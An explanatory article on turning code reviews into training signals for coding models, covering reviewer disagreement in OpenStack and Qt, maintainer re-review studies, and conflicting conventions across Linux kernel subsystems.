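# Learning from Code Review When Reviewers Disagree and Projects Follow Different Conventions

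## How a code review becomes a training signal

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Many commercial and open-source projects work this way, and the public ones leave a record of each proposed change, the comments on it and the outcome. Developers of coding models (language models that write and edit software) use that record as training data. Automated tests can show that code runs correctly, and reviews add people's opinions about whether they want to keep it. Review-derived supervision is the training signal that developers take from reviewers' comments, scores and requested changes.

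Two reviewers of the same change sometimes ask for opposite things, and a change that one project accepts can break another's rules. Anyone who trains a model on code reviews has to decide how to handle these contradictions.

### From proposal to merge

Much of this data comes from GitHub, a code-hosting site. A review there starts when an author opens a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for merging into a project. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, each reviewer submits one of three decisions: comment, approve or request changes. A maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes, then decides whether to merge or close the pull request. Anyone who can read the repository may review, so on a public project some reviews come from people without that authority. Some other review tools also let reviewers attach a numerical score.

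In Google's published account of its code review process, the author uploads a snapshot of the change, and reviewers comment on the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The author must resolve some of these comments, while others are only informational. The author then revises the code and uploads a new snapshot, perhaps several times, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

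Google requires three approvals for a code change. A fellow engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that it belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language confirms that it follows the company's style. In most reviews one person gives all three. This saves time, but a single recorded approval can then cover three different judgments, and anyone who trains a model on the approval alone cannot tell them apart.

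### Comments, revisions and decisions

In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) divide automated review into three tasks: predicting whether submitted code needs revision, writing a comment on it, and revising the code based on the comment. To train a model to write comments, developers show it a code change and adjust its weights so that the human reviewer's words become more probable. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier work counted every comment equally. Such training treats two of their examples as equally good answers to copy: a reviewer's warning that a line would crash if a new value turned out to be null, and another's opinion that a full stop would look better than a semicolon in some messages.

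Many comments are not usable answers. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, drew 383 examples at random from a widely used dataset and judged that a model could not reasonably produce 184 of the comments (48%) from the diff alone. Of these, 98 proposed no change, usually because they were questions or passing remarks, and 25 were too vague or uncertain. The other 61 depended on something outside the diff. This is hidden context, information that shaped a judgment but is missing from the training data. A project's unwritten rules can also be hidden context.

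Developers can also train a model to imitate reviewers less strictly. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, first trained a model to copy comments and then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. One version of the score measured how close the generated comment was in meaning to the human one. Another measured whether a model acting on the comment would make the same edits as the code's author. Both versions allow different wording but still carry the original reviewer's preferences, because the target is either that reviewer's comment or the edit that followed it.

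**Revisions as preference pairs.** A review that leads to changes leaves at least two versions of the code, and a developer can treat the later version as preferred to the earlier one. Such pairs commonly serve to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs and whose scores then train another model. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability:

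$$P(\text{later version preferred}) = \sigma(r_{\text{later}} - r_{\text{earlier}})$$

Here $r$ is the score of a version, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Two versions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a version with a 2-point lead has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices probable. Only the difference between the scores matters, so whatever the two versions have in common cancels out.

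*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs for code, partly from the code before and after individual GitHub commits (saved sets of edits). The accompanying benchmark includes mined commits only if they belonged to merged pull requests and nobody had reverted them. The paper treats the merge as a sign that people had endorsed the edit.

A pair of original and revised code records one acceptable revision out of many. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) makes this point about models that learn to turn original code directly into revised code. Models that also see the reviewer's comment do better, presumably because the comment narrows down which revision the reviewer wanted.

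**Decisions as rewards.** A developer can also reduce a review to its outcome, counting a merge as 1 and a refusal as 0. The simplest use of this number is to filter training data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests and trained a model to reproduce the edits in about 2 million of them. They excluded unmerged pull requests, which made up nearly a quarter of the total, along with changes made by bots and changes that touched no core source code.

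Reinforcement learning can also use refusals. No maintainer has time to judge every attempt a model makes in training, so developers can fit a reward model to past decisions and use it to judge the attempts instead. OpenAI (2025) said it trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, with reinforcement learning to mirror "human style and PR [pull request] preferences".

Whether a pull request was merged or rejected is a noisy label, though. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests written by AI agents and concludes that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent's performance. Some rejections may come from workflow constraints or from reasons that no reviewer wrote down, and some merges depended on human help.

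### Pooling and conditioning

Whatever form the signal takes, the developer has to choose what information about its origin to give the model. Pooling means training one reward on all reviewers' judgments without including the project or reviewer each came from. The reward then depends only on the task and the proposed code, so a given change gets the same score wherever it is submitted. Conditioning means giving the model the project or reviewer as an input, so the same change can score differently across projects or reviewers.

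The reward models of Paul and colleagues use the same mechanism with a different input. A short text specifies which criterion to apply, such as security or readability, and the model can rank the same two pieces of code differently depending on the criterion. In training, 65% of the examples included a single criterion, 20% included a general text listing all of them, and 15% included none. A version of their 8-billion-parameter model trained without criteria chose the preferred code 87.88% of the time. Giving the model the general list at test time raised this only to 88.16%, whereas naming the specific criterion brought the full model to 89.78%. The gain is modest, but it came from specifying which standard applied, and a project's name or rules could replace the criterion in the input.

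### Projects P and Q

Suppose two projects, P and Q, contain the same fault. A function looks up a customer's record and gets null, a special value meaning "nothing here", if the customer doesn't exist. The next line uses the result as a record, so the program crashes when the result is null. Both projects need a null check, which tests for this case before the result is used.

P and Q differ on what the function should do when the check finds a null. P wants it to raise an exception, which interrupts normal execution and passes the problem up to code that can catch it. Q wants it to return the error as an ordinary value that the calling code must inspect. Real organisations also disagree about this. Schwartz notes in *Style Guides and Rules* that Google's C++ rules disallow exceptions, which are widely used outside the company.

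Two of P's reviewers, Ana and Ben, also disagree about the short block of code that performs the check. Ana wants it moved into a helper function, a small named function that the main one calls. Ben wants it left in place, where a reader can see everything at once. P has no rule about this.

Each of these opinions has a different owner. Everyone shares the wish for a null check, and this part of a judgment is quality. The way to report errors is a convention, a practice that a project's members share and expect contributors to follow, written down or not. The helper function is a matter of taste, a preference of one reviewer that the project as a whole has not adopted. And if Ben misreads the diff on a bad afternoon and rejects a fix he would normally approve, that is noise. Put together:

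> judgment = quality(change) + convention(project, change) + taste(reviewer, change) + noise

The words in brackets show what each term depends on. Some invented numbers make the consequences visible. Let the null check be worth 3 points, let the project's preferred way of reporting errors add 1 point and the other way subtract 1, and let the helper function be worth half a point either way to Ana and Ben and nothing to a reviewer in Q. Without noise, the scores are:

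| Proposed change | Ana (P) | Ben (P) | Reviewer in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No null check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null check, exception, helper function | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Null check, exception, code left in place | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Null check, error value, helper function | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Null check, error value, code left in place | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

All three reviewers rank every fix above no fix, so a model can learn the value of the null check from any of them without information about which reviewer gave the ranking. Reviewers in different projects disagree about exceptions. If their labels are pooled, the labels contradict each other and the learned reward is a compromise. Giving the model the project as an input removes the contradiction, because Ana and Ben both rate the exception 2 points higher, while the reviewer in Q rates it 2 points lower.

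Identifying the project doesn't help predict Ana's and Ben's judgments on the helper function, because both work in P and their preferences are equally strong in opposite directions. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons from each, the best prediction a model can make from the project alone is 50%. Adding the reviewer's identity would make their past judgments predictable, but it wouldn't settle what the model should write next time. When a coding agent writes code, the repository is normally known, but the reviewer may not be. Even if the reviewer is known, P has no rule that its code should follow Ana's habits when she reviews it.

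### Telling the terms apart in real data

Statisticians have long used models that give each group its own term. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses three inputs to predict whether a pull request will be merged: the agent that wrote it, the "development quarter" (how far along it falls in the repository's sequence of agent-written pull requests), and a separate baseline for each repository. The baseline accounts for some projects merging more readily than others. It cannot represent the difference between P and Q, which may merge equally often but follow different conventions. The convention term above therefore depends on the change as well as the project.

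Whether a developer can separate taste, conventions and noise also depends on who reviewed what. If Ana were P's only reviewer, her taste and P's conventions would be indistinguishable in the data. To separate them, the developer needs several reviewers in one project, preferably judging the same changes. Repeated judgments by one person on similar questions are needed to separate taste from noise. In practice, "noise" is whatever the recorded inputs don't predict, so part of it is unrecorded context that a developer with a fuller record could assign to one of the other terms.

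*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses merge decisions on GitHub pull requests among its preference labels and gives a related formula. It splits a preference into what a program can check, what people can put into words, what a model can learn only from examples, and a remainder for "noise & personal preference". This formula sorts standards by how they can be expressed, while the earlier four-part formula sorts them by whose they are. One category in the earlier formula can therefore span several in this one. A project convention, for example, may be a formatting rule that a tool enforces or a habit that nobody in the project could state. Leaving personal preference in the remainder suits a study of shared standards, but it is less suitable when Ana writes a large part of the training data, because her taste is consistent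 and a model will learn it.

### When taste becomes convention

The decomposition is a simplification, and its terms do not always add up. For example, an exception in code that nobody designed to handle exceptions breaks convention and may also be a bug. Quality is not wholly universal either. Schwartz observes that one organisation may value a small memory footprint while another values new language features. The boundary between taste and convention is the least stable part, because projects deliberately move it.

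Under Google's guidance for reviewers, both Ana and Ben should defer to the author. A reviewer should accept the author's choice if the author can show that several designs are equally valid, and should accept the author's style if no earlier style exists. The guidance also lets a reviewer ask for consistency with the existing code when no other rule applies, so once a reviewer accepts one author's habit, later authors may have to follow it.

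Conventions can also change formally. Any Google engineer can propose a change to a style guide, and a small group of language experts decides by weighing the trade-offs. Chromium, the open-source browser project, lets the owners of one part of its code add local style requirements, which they should document and ideally enforce with tools. If Ana owned such a part of P and wrote down a rule about helper functions, she would be stating a convention in her next comment about them, even if she used the same words as last month. A training set therefore needs the date of each judgment and the rules in force on that date, as well as the names of the project and the reviewer.

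## How often reviewers disagree about the same change

Researchers have rarely counted how often code reviewers contradict each other. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists only two studies of agreement among reviewers. The most detailed counts come from the communities behind OpenStack, an open-source platform for running cloud services, and Qt, an open-source toolkit for building applications. Both use Gerrit, a review tool in which each reviewer can score a patch (a proposed change).

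### Opposing scores in OpenStack and Qt

Gerrit scores run from −2 to +2. A +1 means the reviewer agrees with the patch, a −1 means they disagree, and a 0 is an abstention. A +2 approves the patch for integration (these communities' term for merging), and a −2 blocks it. Only members of a project's core team can give a +2 or a −2.

In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues examined the 49,694 patches that had more than one reviewer in the two most active projects in each community. They counted a patch's scores as divergent if different reviewers gave the same revision at least one positive and one negative score. If a reviewer later changed a score, the researchers counted only the first one because they wanted initial opinions.

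Reviewers gave divergent scores to 15% of these patches in Qt Creator, 19% in QtBase, 32% in OpenStack's Nova and 37% in its Neutron. Across the four projects, that is 13,633 patches, or 27%. Most of the disagreements were mild. In just over half of them, no reviewer went beyond +1 or −1, and only 466 patches received both a +2 and a −2.

One of those 466 was a QtBase patch. The first reviewer gave it a +2. Another then gave it a −2, arguing that it needed a broader scope before it could be merged. The two sides debated this for five days without agreeing. A month later the author, who had taken no part in the discussion, abandoned the patch. The author had contributed to QtBase several times before but never submitted another patch to it.

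That outcome was not typical. Patches with positive and negative scores of equal strength eventually went in 71% of the time on average, though the rate varied with the strength of the scores and the order in which they arrived:

| Scores, in order of arrival | Share eventually integrated (range across the four projects) |
|---|---|
| +2, then −2 | 43–58% |
| −2, then +2 | 75–94% |
| +2, then −1 | 81–88% |
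| −1, then +2 | 90–96% |
| +1, then −2 | 19–59% |
| −2, then +1 | 33–56% |
| +1, then −1 | 69–81% |
| −1, then +1 | 65–90% |

The order of votes matters most when a patch receives both a +2 and a −2. Hirao and colleagues suggest that a supporter who arrives late can encourage the author to revise the patch and save it from rejection. But a +2 is permission to integrate, so a core reviewer who has already decided to accept the patch may simply give the +2 last. In that case, the order reflects the decision rather than causing it.

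### What the opposing scores were about

The researchers read a random sample of 630 patches from Nova and QtBase that had received both a +1 and a −1, and found no real disagreement in 407 of them (65%). Typically, the reviewer who gave the −1 had noticed a problem that the other had missed, and the other waited for the next revision without disputing the point. Votes of +2 and −2 on the same patch nearly always reflected real disagreement, with only 12 exceptions among roughly 300 patches.

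If 65% of all the +1 and −1 pairs in the four projects were false alarms, the share of patches with real disagreement would fall from 27% to about 18%. It could fall further, since nobody checked the more than 5,000 patches that received both a +2 and a −1. But reviewers can also disagree in person, over successive revisions, or in comments without giving opposite scores. The count misses all of these disagreements, so Hirao and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

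Even the real disagreements often arose from something outside the code. Among abandoned patches that had received both a +2 and a −2, the main objection was external to the patch in 54% of cases in Nova and 61% in QtBase. Usually someone had already fixed the problem elsewhere, or the patch did not fit the release schedule. In Nova, a senior member can use a "procedural −2" to hold back patches while the team stabilises a release. Most of the other objections were about design.

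The same is true of integrated patches. In Nova, 61% of those that had received both a +2 and a −2 were merged without any revision to address the objection. Usually this was because the release date had passed, and in a few cases someone had persuaded the objector. A reward model trained to treat every −2 as a sign of bad code would partly learn Nova's release schedule. That schedule is hidden context, because the diff doesn't include the date of the next release.

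### Why the scores are not independent votes

In Gerrit, each reviewer can see the earlier scores and comments. If the second reviewer has read the first one's objection before voting, two negative scores may be only slightly stronger evidence against a patch than one, because the votes are not independent.

Visible scores also affect who votes. Hirao and colleagues point to "lazy consensus", the habit of staying out of a discussion once someone else has raised a concern. A reviewer who would have given a +1 sees a −1 and leaves, so the record contains one negative vote where separate voting would have produced a split. A patch that is collecting approvals, by contrast, may put pressure on a doubtful reviewer to speak up before it is merged. This fits the order of votes in the study, where the negative score came after the positive one in 70% of cases according to its summary, or 80% if the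 patterns in its table are added up.

Experiments give less reason to worry about bias in what reviewers notice. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review code, some with an earlier reviewer's comment in view. They expected the comment to draw attention to one kind of bug at the expense of others, but found no effect for three of the four bugs. The exception was a missing check for null values, which reviewers do not normally look for. Those who saw a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another.

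Spadini and colleagues also describe Thongtanunam and Hassan's observational study of tens of thousands of patches. Reviewers were more likely to vote for a patch the more feedback they had exchanged with its author and the more often the two had worked together. This is an association, and a reviewer may have good reasons to trust a colleague. Evidence from outside software is also mixed. A randomised trial in academic peer review, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), found no sign that reviewers stick to their first score, but it excluded, by design, the social pressure of defending that score in front of others.

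**The number of reviewers.** OpenStack normally requires two +2 scores before integration and Qt requires one. Patches without divergent scores had about 2.2 reviewers on average in the Qt projects and nearly 4 in the OpenStack ones. More reviewers mean more chances for a split. If each of $n$ reviewers independently gives a positive score with probability $q$, the chance that a patch receives both kinds is

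$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.9$, two reviewers split on 18% of patches and four split on 34%. These figures are close to the real ones for Qt and OpenStack, even though every reviewer in the calculation is equally strict. Real votes aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason not to conclude that OpenStack's reviewers are more prone to disagree than Qt's.

A patch with one reviewer can't show disagreement. The share of patches with only one reviewer was 18% in Nova, 20% in Neutron, 67% in QtBase and 84% in Qt Creator. Divergent scores therefore appear in just 2.4% of all Qt Creator patches, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how often a second reviewer would have objected.

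*The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement among Reviewers*, an earlier study of the same communities by Hirao, Ihara and colleagues (2016), compared votes with final decisions. The decision did not follow the majority for 15% of patches in Qt and 31% in OpenStack, but these shares seem to include ties. Going by the paper's voting tables, projects decided against a strict majority for about 2.5% of patches in Qt and 21% in OpenStack. For example, OpenStack abandoned 467 of the 2,721 patches that had two positive votes and one negative.

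The 2016 study also gave each reviewer a level of agreement, the share of their past votes that matched what happened next. More experienced reviewers had higher levels. Reviews that included someone with a low level took longer and drew more comments. As a measure of reliability for weighting training data, the level has two flaws. A +1 counts as a disagreement whenever the author later revises the patch, even slightly. And, as the paper acknowledges, ordinary reviewers are likely to go along with committers, who have more authority, so a high level may partly measure deference.

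### METR's second look at merged patches

Researchers can avoid the problem of visible votes by asking a maintainer to take a fresh look at changes that a project has already merged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 as part of a study of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made up of real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to decide whether a patch has solved an issue, and METR wanted to know how many of the patches that pass those tests a maintainer would accept.

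In the study, four active maintainers from three projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by AI models and 47 written by people, which the projects had merged. They said whether they would accept each patch or request changes. Nobody told them which patches people had written or that some had already been merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR took this as a measure of noise in the review process and divided every acceptance rate by it:

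$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate}}{0.68}$$

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time thus gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as merged human work. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward.

The adjustment assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human patches reduced the acceptance rate of AI patches by the same proportion. It also relies on only 47 human patches, of which maintainers accepted 68%. A simple 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% for AI patches could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

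The 68% depends on the study's conditions as well as on how often maintainers agree, so the remaining 32% is not the rate at which they disagree with each other. The person who judged a patch in the study was not necessarily the person who had merged it. The issues were old, and a project's standards may have changed since. The maintainers worked without continuous integration (the automated tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request) and had to rely on METR's statement that the patches had passed a test-based grader. There was also no revision round, so a request for a small fix counted as a refusal, whereas in an ordinary review the maintainer could merge the fixed patch an hour later. Many refusals were probably of this kind, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

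Some conditions, however, made approval more likely. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the maintainers may have recognised a patch that their own project had merged.

The study yields no agreement rate even for scikit-learn, which had two maintainers taking part, because METR split the patches between them at random and they did not judge the same ones. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw further attempts at the same issue, and found no evidence of either.

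### Independent judgments of the same change

To measure agreement directly, several people have to judge the same change without seeing each other's answers. A few recent studies have done this, mostly to check the labels in a dataset, and they usually report a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

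Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement can mislead because two reviewers who each approve 90% of changes at random will agree on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0. A drawback of kappa is that it drops when nearly all the changes belong in one category. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), raters judged whether patches from two repair tools fixed the underlying fault. They agreed 81% and 86% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.57 and 0.62. The paper attributes the low kappas to the fact that a large majority of the patches fixed the fault.

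The most informative of these studies is *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from Google. In its first stage, three of its authors rated 52 machine-written patches for five bugs. Every patch passed the relevant test. Each rater saw the bug report and the correct fix, wrote their own requirements for a valid patch, and labelled each patch valid or invalid. Kappa across the three raters was 0.31. When two raters used the same list of requirements, it rose to between 0.53 and 0.84, depending on the pair.

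The raters also relabelled the patches using someone else's list. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.35 to 0.49, not much higher than the 0.19 to 0.39 between two people who each used their own list. Changing the criteria therefore altered the labels nearly as much as changing the person. This gives some hope that writing standards down could reduce disagreement, though the sample included only five bugs.

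Raters still disagreed when they shared criteria. In a larger round, three raters used carefully edited requirements to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs and were unanimous on 81 (70%). Shi and colleagues traced 15 of the other 34 cases to a rater overlooking a requirement, 9 to differences over whether to accept unnecessary changes, 8 to ambiguous requirements, and only 2 to disagreement about whether the code worked. In the earlier formula, the oversights are noise, while the disputes over unnecessary changes, which a rule could settle, are about taste or convention.

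Agreement varies widely across other studies. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 62% of the patches. For *MLOps-Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators checked ten patches written by an AI agent and agreed on eight. A third annotator accepted the other two. Agreement was lowest in *VeeReview* (2026), where raters labelled 25 pull requests with a kappa of 0.154. For part of the set, one rater's labels followed whether the project had merged the pull request, although the instructions said not to use this information. Hiding the other raters' votes evidently doesn't prevent bias if raters can still see whether a pull request was merged.

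People agree much more about what happened in a review than about whether the code is good. The annotators in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reached a kappa of about 0.90 when they classified the reasons for rejections. They were reading a record and could answer "unknown" if it contained no reason.

Most of these raters were outsiders to the code they judged. There seems to be no study in which several maintainers of one project separately decide whether to merge the same change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write the merge criteria for their own projects and called that work "inherently subjective", but gave no agreement rate. The Google and Le figures suggest that competent reviewers agree unanimously on the validity of roughly two-thirds of patches. Whether to merge is a broader question with more room for taste, so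 I expect maintainers to agree less often unless they share firm conventions.

### Final decision or full set of votes

For a contested change a developer can use the project's final decision as the label, or keep every reviewer's vote. Suppose two reviewers approve a patch, one opposes it, and the maintainer merges it. The final decision gives a label of 1, exactly as if all three had approved. The votes can serve as three separate labels or as an average of 0.67. Some cases from the studies above, together with one from a project called Airbyte, show what each label leaves out:

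| Change | Final decision | Votes | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QtBase patch with disputed scope | Abandoned | +2, −2 | The author never joined the discussion |
| Nova patch submitted late in a release | Integrated after the release | Approval, then a block | The objection was to the date |
| Patch with a bug that one reviewer missed | Depends on the next revision | +1, −1 | The reviewers may not disagree |
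| Airbyte pull request merged by its own author | Merged | No approval | Nobody else endorsed it |

The final decision is useful because someone with authority made it, usually after reading the objections, and it exists for almost every closed pull request. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how close the decision was, or whether there was any vote at all. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 162 pull requests by human authors in Airbyte's repository and found that someone other than the author had approved only 17 of them. The project still merged 152, and the author did the merging in 136 of those, so a merge there often means that a trusted person wanted their own change.

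Keeping every vote preserves the split, so a model can learn that some changes are contentious. But if two of three reviewers approve, the average is 0.67 whether the third voted −1 over a bug the others missed or over a name they disliked. If it was a bug, the other two would probably change their minds once they saw it, and the right label is close to 0. Averaging also gives a newcomer's +1 the same weight as a core member's, and treats votes as independent even when reviewers followed earlier votes.

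Researchers who collect their own labels often keep the majority label and discard the rest. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three developers compared the same 100 pairs of patches, and the analysis excluded pairs that ended in a tie or without a majority. This gives cleaner data, but it removes the cases in which standards differ and can make a model look more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that an AI judge's labels matched the human consensus on 87% of the patches where the raters had been unanimous, and on 78% of all patches.

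A developer using Gerrit data can keep both labels, along with each vote's time, its revision and the voter's role. GitHub's records often lack enough detail for that. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) sorted 3,109 reviewed pull requests by the type of review they received. Reviewers approved 4%, requested changes on 16% and only commented on 79%. Comments without a vote don't imply opposition, since projects merged 68% of the comment-only pull requests where all the commenters were human. For most of this data, a developer who wants votes has to infer them from the comments.

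## How standards differ from one project to another

The clearest documented cases of conflicting standards come from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel is a single repository, but different groups maintain its subsystems and can set their own rules. In *Reverse Christmas trees*, a comment on the news site LWN, Corbet (2018) described these differences as an obstacle for new developers and many of the rules as unwritten. Kernel developers review changes by email, under subject lines that begin with the part of the code affected, such as *net* for networking.

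### Layout rules in the kernel

Functions in C, the kernel's main language, usually begin with a list of variables. The networking subsystem wants that list in order from the longest line to the shortest, a layout known as a "reverse Christmas tree":

```c
struct net_device *dev;
int err, count;
u8 id;
```

The order doesn't change what these lines do. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, if one variable needs another for its starting value, contributors should keep the order and assign the value further down. Corbet wrote that only a few kernel maintainers insisted on this layout, while most didn't care or thought it silly. A patch that networking maintainers send back for its variable order could therefore pass elsewhere without comment.

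Even in networking, the preference for sorted declarations depends on the kind of change. The maintainers discourage patches that only reorder existing declarations, because they think the disruption outweighs the benefit of tidier code. A model that learned this preference from networking reviews would be right about new code but would wrongly favor these patches.

Conventions for multi-line comments once conflicted more sharply. An older version of *Networking subsystem (netdev)* called for the text to start on the same line as the opening marker, whereas most of the kernel put the marker on its own line. In the thread *bridge* (2012), David Miller, the main networking maintainer, asked a contributor to use the networking form. Another developer wondered why networking should be special, and the answer was "a determined maintainer with a strong desire for consistency". Three months later,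 in an exchange with Petazzoni in *net* (2012), the reviewer Sergei Shtylyov objected to a patch that converted a driver's comments to the networking form, citing the kernel-wide style guide.

Networking dropped its comment rule in August 2024, after Berg (2024) proposed the change in *net*. Anyone learning from older reviews that enforce the rule would pick up an outdated convention.

### Opposite fixes for the same line

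Other conventions affect how a program runs. C code that requests memory must also release it, even when a function fails partway through. Traditionally, each error path jumps to a block of clean-up code at the end of the function. In a newer method, the programmer marks the variable with `__free()`, and the compiler adds the code that releases the memory.

*Scope-based Cleanup Helpers*, a kernel-wide guide in the Linux kernel documentation, recommends scope-based cleanup because the older method often causes subtle leaks. The IIO subsystem, which handles sensors and similar devices, accepted a conversion to the newer method by Sa (2024, *iio*), and the reviewer who replied called the series "very nice". The networking subsystem, however, discourages direct use of `__free()`, one of these helpers, in its core code and drivers.

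Gleixner (2025), in *ptp*, encountered this difference with a patch for clock code shared by networking and timekeeping. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, suggested skipping the patch but left the decision open because the code was shared. Gleixner remarked that networking's documentation gave no reason for its rule, then rewrote the patch without `__free()`.

Two months later, a networking driver by Kory Maincent came up for review in an exchange with Kicinski (2025), in *net*. It contained this line:

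```c
struct pd692x0_manager *manager __free(kfree) = NULL;
```

Both sets of rules discourage the line, but they call for conflicting fixes. Under networking's policy, which Maincent hadn't known about, the problem is `__free()` itself, and Maincent offered to remove it. Under the kernel-wide guidance, the problem is `= NULL`, and the author should keep `__free()` but declare the variable where the code obtains the memory, even if that is halfway down the function. Networking's policy also discourages declaring variables mid-function.

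The kernel-wide rule exists because the compiler runs automatic clean-ups in the reverse order of the declarations. Suppose a function declares an object at the top and later takes a lock that protects a shared list. If an error occurs, the function releases the lock first and then removes the object from the list without protection. Sorting declarations by length is therefore safe for ordinary variables but could introduce a bug when variables have automatic clean-up.

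If a training set recorded only that a reviewer requested changes to Maincent's line, the label would be the same under either policy. A model would also need the reviewer's comment to learn which way to revise the line.

Projects also differ in how they handle locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. In functions longer than 20 lines, networking discourages the helper `guard()` and considers `scoped_guard()` more readable. In IIO, Torokhov (2026) first submitted a patch with `scoped_guard()`, then replaced it with `guard()` inside a visible loop, saying the maintainer preferred it. Jonathan Cameron (2026) objected to `scoped_guard()` because it is a hidden loop, so a `break` inside it can do something the reader doesn't expect. Another reviewer found the new version less readable but approved it.

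Some of these rules began as one person's preference. In *docs*, the commit that added networking's guidance on these helpers, Kicinski described the 20-line limit as "a bit of my own invention" and invited disagreement. Three other developers had reviewed the text, and contributors now encounter the limit as a subsystem rule.

These cases also show that conditioning on a repository's name may not be enough, since networking and IIO share a repository. A developer can usually identify the subsystem from the path of the changed file, but Gleixner's clock code belonged to two subsystems.

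### Arbitrary rules and rules with a local reason

The order of variable declarations is close to arbitrary, because networking code would work equally well with the opposite order. Other rules depend on facts about the project. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, offers helpers much like the Linux kernel's, but the Zephyr Project's *Scope-based Cleanup Helpers* reserves them for applications and keeps them out of Zephyr's own kernel, because some compilers used to build Zephyr may not support the feature they rely on. Rules can also depend on performance needs, as in Schwartz's example of an organisation that values a small memory footprint.

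Whether a project welcomes a patch can depend on where the project is in its release cycle. The kernel's networking project keeps one version of its code for fixes and another, `net-next`, for new features. When each kernel release cycle begins, `net-next` closes for about two weeks, and contributors must not send new features to it. The project's records partly preserve this context by distinguishing patches that maintainers rejected from those they deferred, for example because `net-next` was closed. A developer who labels both outcomes 0 loses this distinction.

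This distinction affects what a model can carry over to a new project. If it has learned that Zephyr avoids the helpers because of its compilers, it can apply the same reasoning to another project with old compilers, and drop the rule once the compilers improve. But it can't infer how to sort variables from a new project's hardware or users, so it has to find that convention in the existing code or in written guidance.

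It isn't always clear whether a convention has a technical reason or is a matter of preference. Networking's documentation expresses scepticism about automatic clean-up without explaining why, so an outsider can't tell whether `__free()` caused trouble there or the maintainers simply dislike it.

### Why developers reject an automated reviewer's comments

These examples prove that standards conflict, but not how often it matters. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, provide a partial measure. They studied CodeRabbit, a tool that uses language models to comment on pull requests, and collected 31,073 of its comments along with developers' replies from 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, raised 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The rejections had these main reasons:

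| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| Intended design trade-off | 23.7% |
| Personal preference | 18.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Already dealt with | 4.7% |

Lin and colleagues group the design trade-offs and personal preferences as misalignment with coding practices. This category accounts for 42.0% of rejections, or about 24% of all comments in the study. In one trade-off, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer replied that they didn't plan to add any while the code was a prototype. In one case of personal preference, CodeRabbit suggested using a loop to shorten some repetitive tests, but the developer thought the existing version was readable enough.

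Misalignment led developers to reject about 32% of CodeRabbit's comments on how easy the code would be to understand and maintain, compared with about 20% of its comments on how the code functioned.

The 42.0% does not measure how often conventions conflict, because the researchers had no category for a project's conventions, and a developer defending a shared rule could be counted under personal preference. The language model GPT-5.1 assigned most of the labels. Its agreement with human labels on a sample was good (a kappa of 0.74), but its instructions were to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the suggestion or called in a colleague. As a result, it probably labeled some ambiguous replies as rejections.

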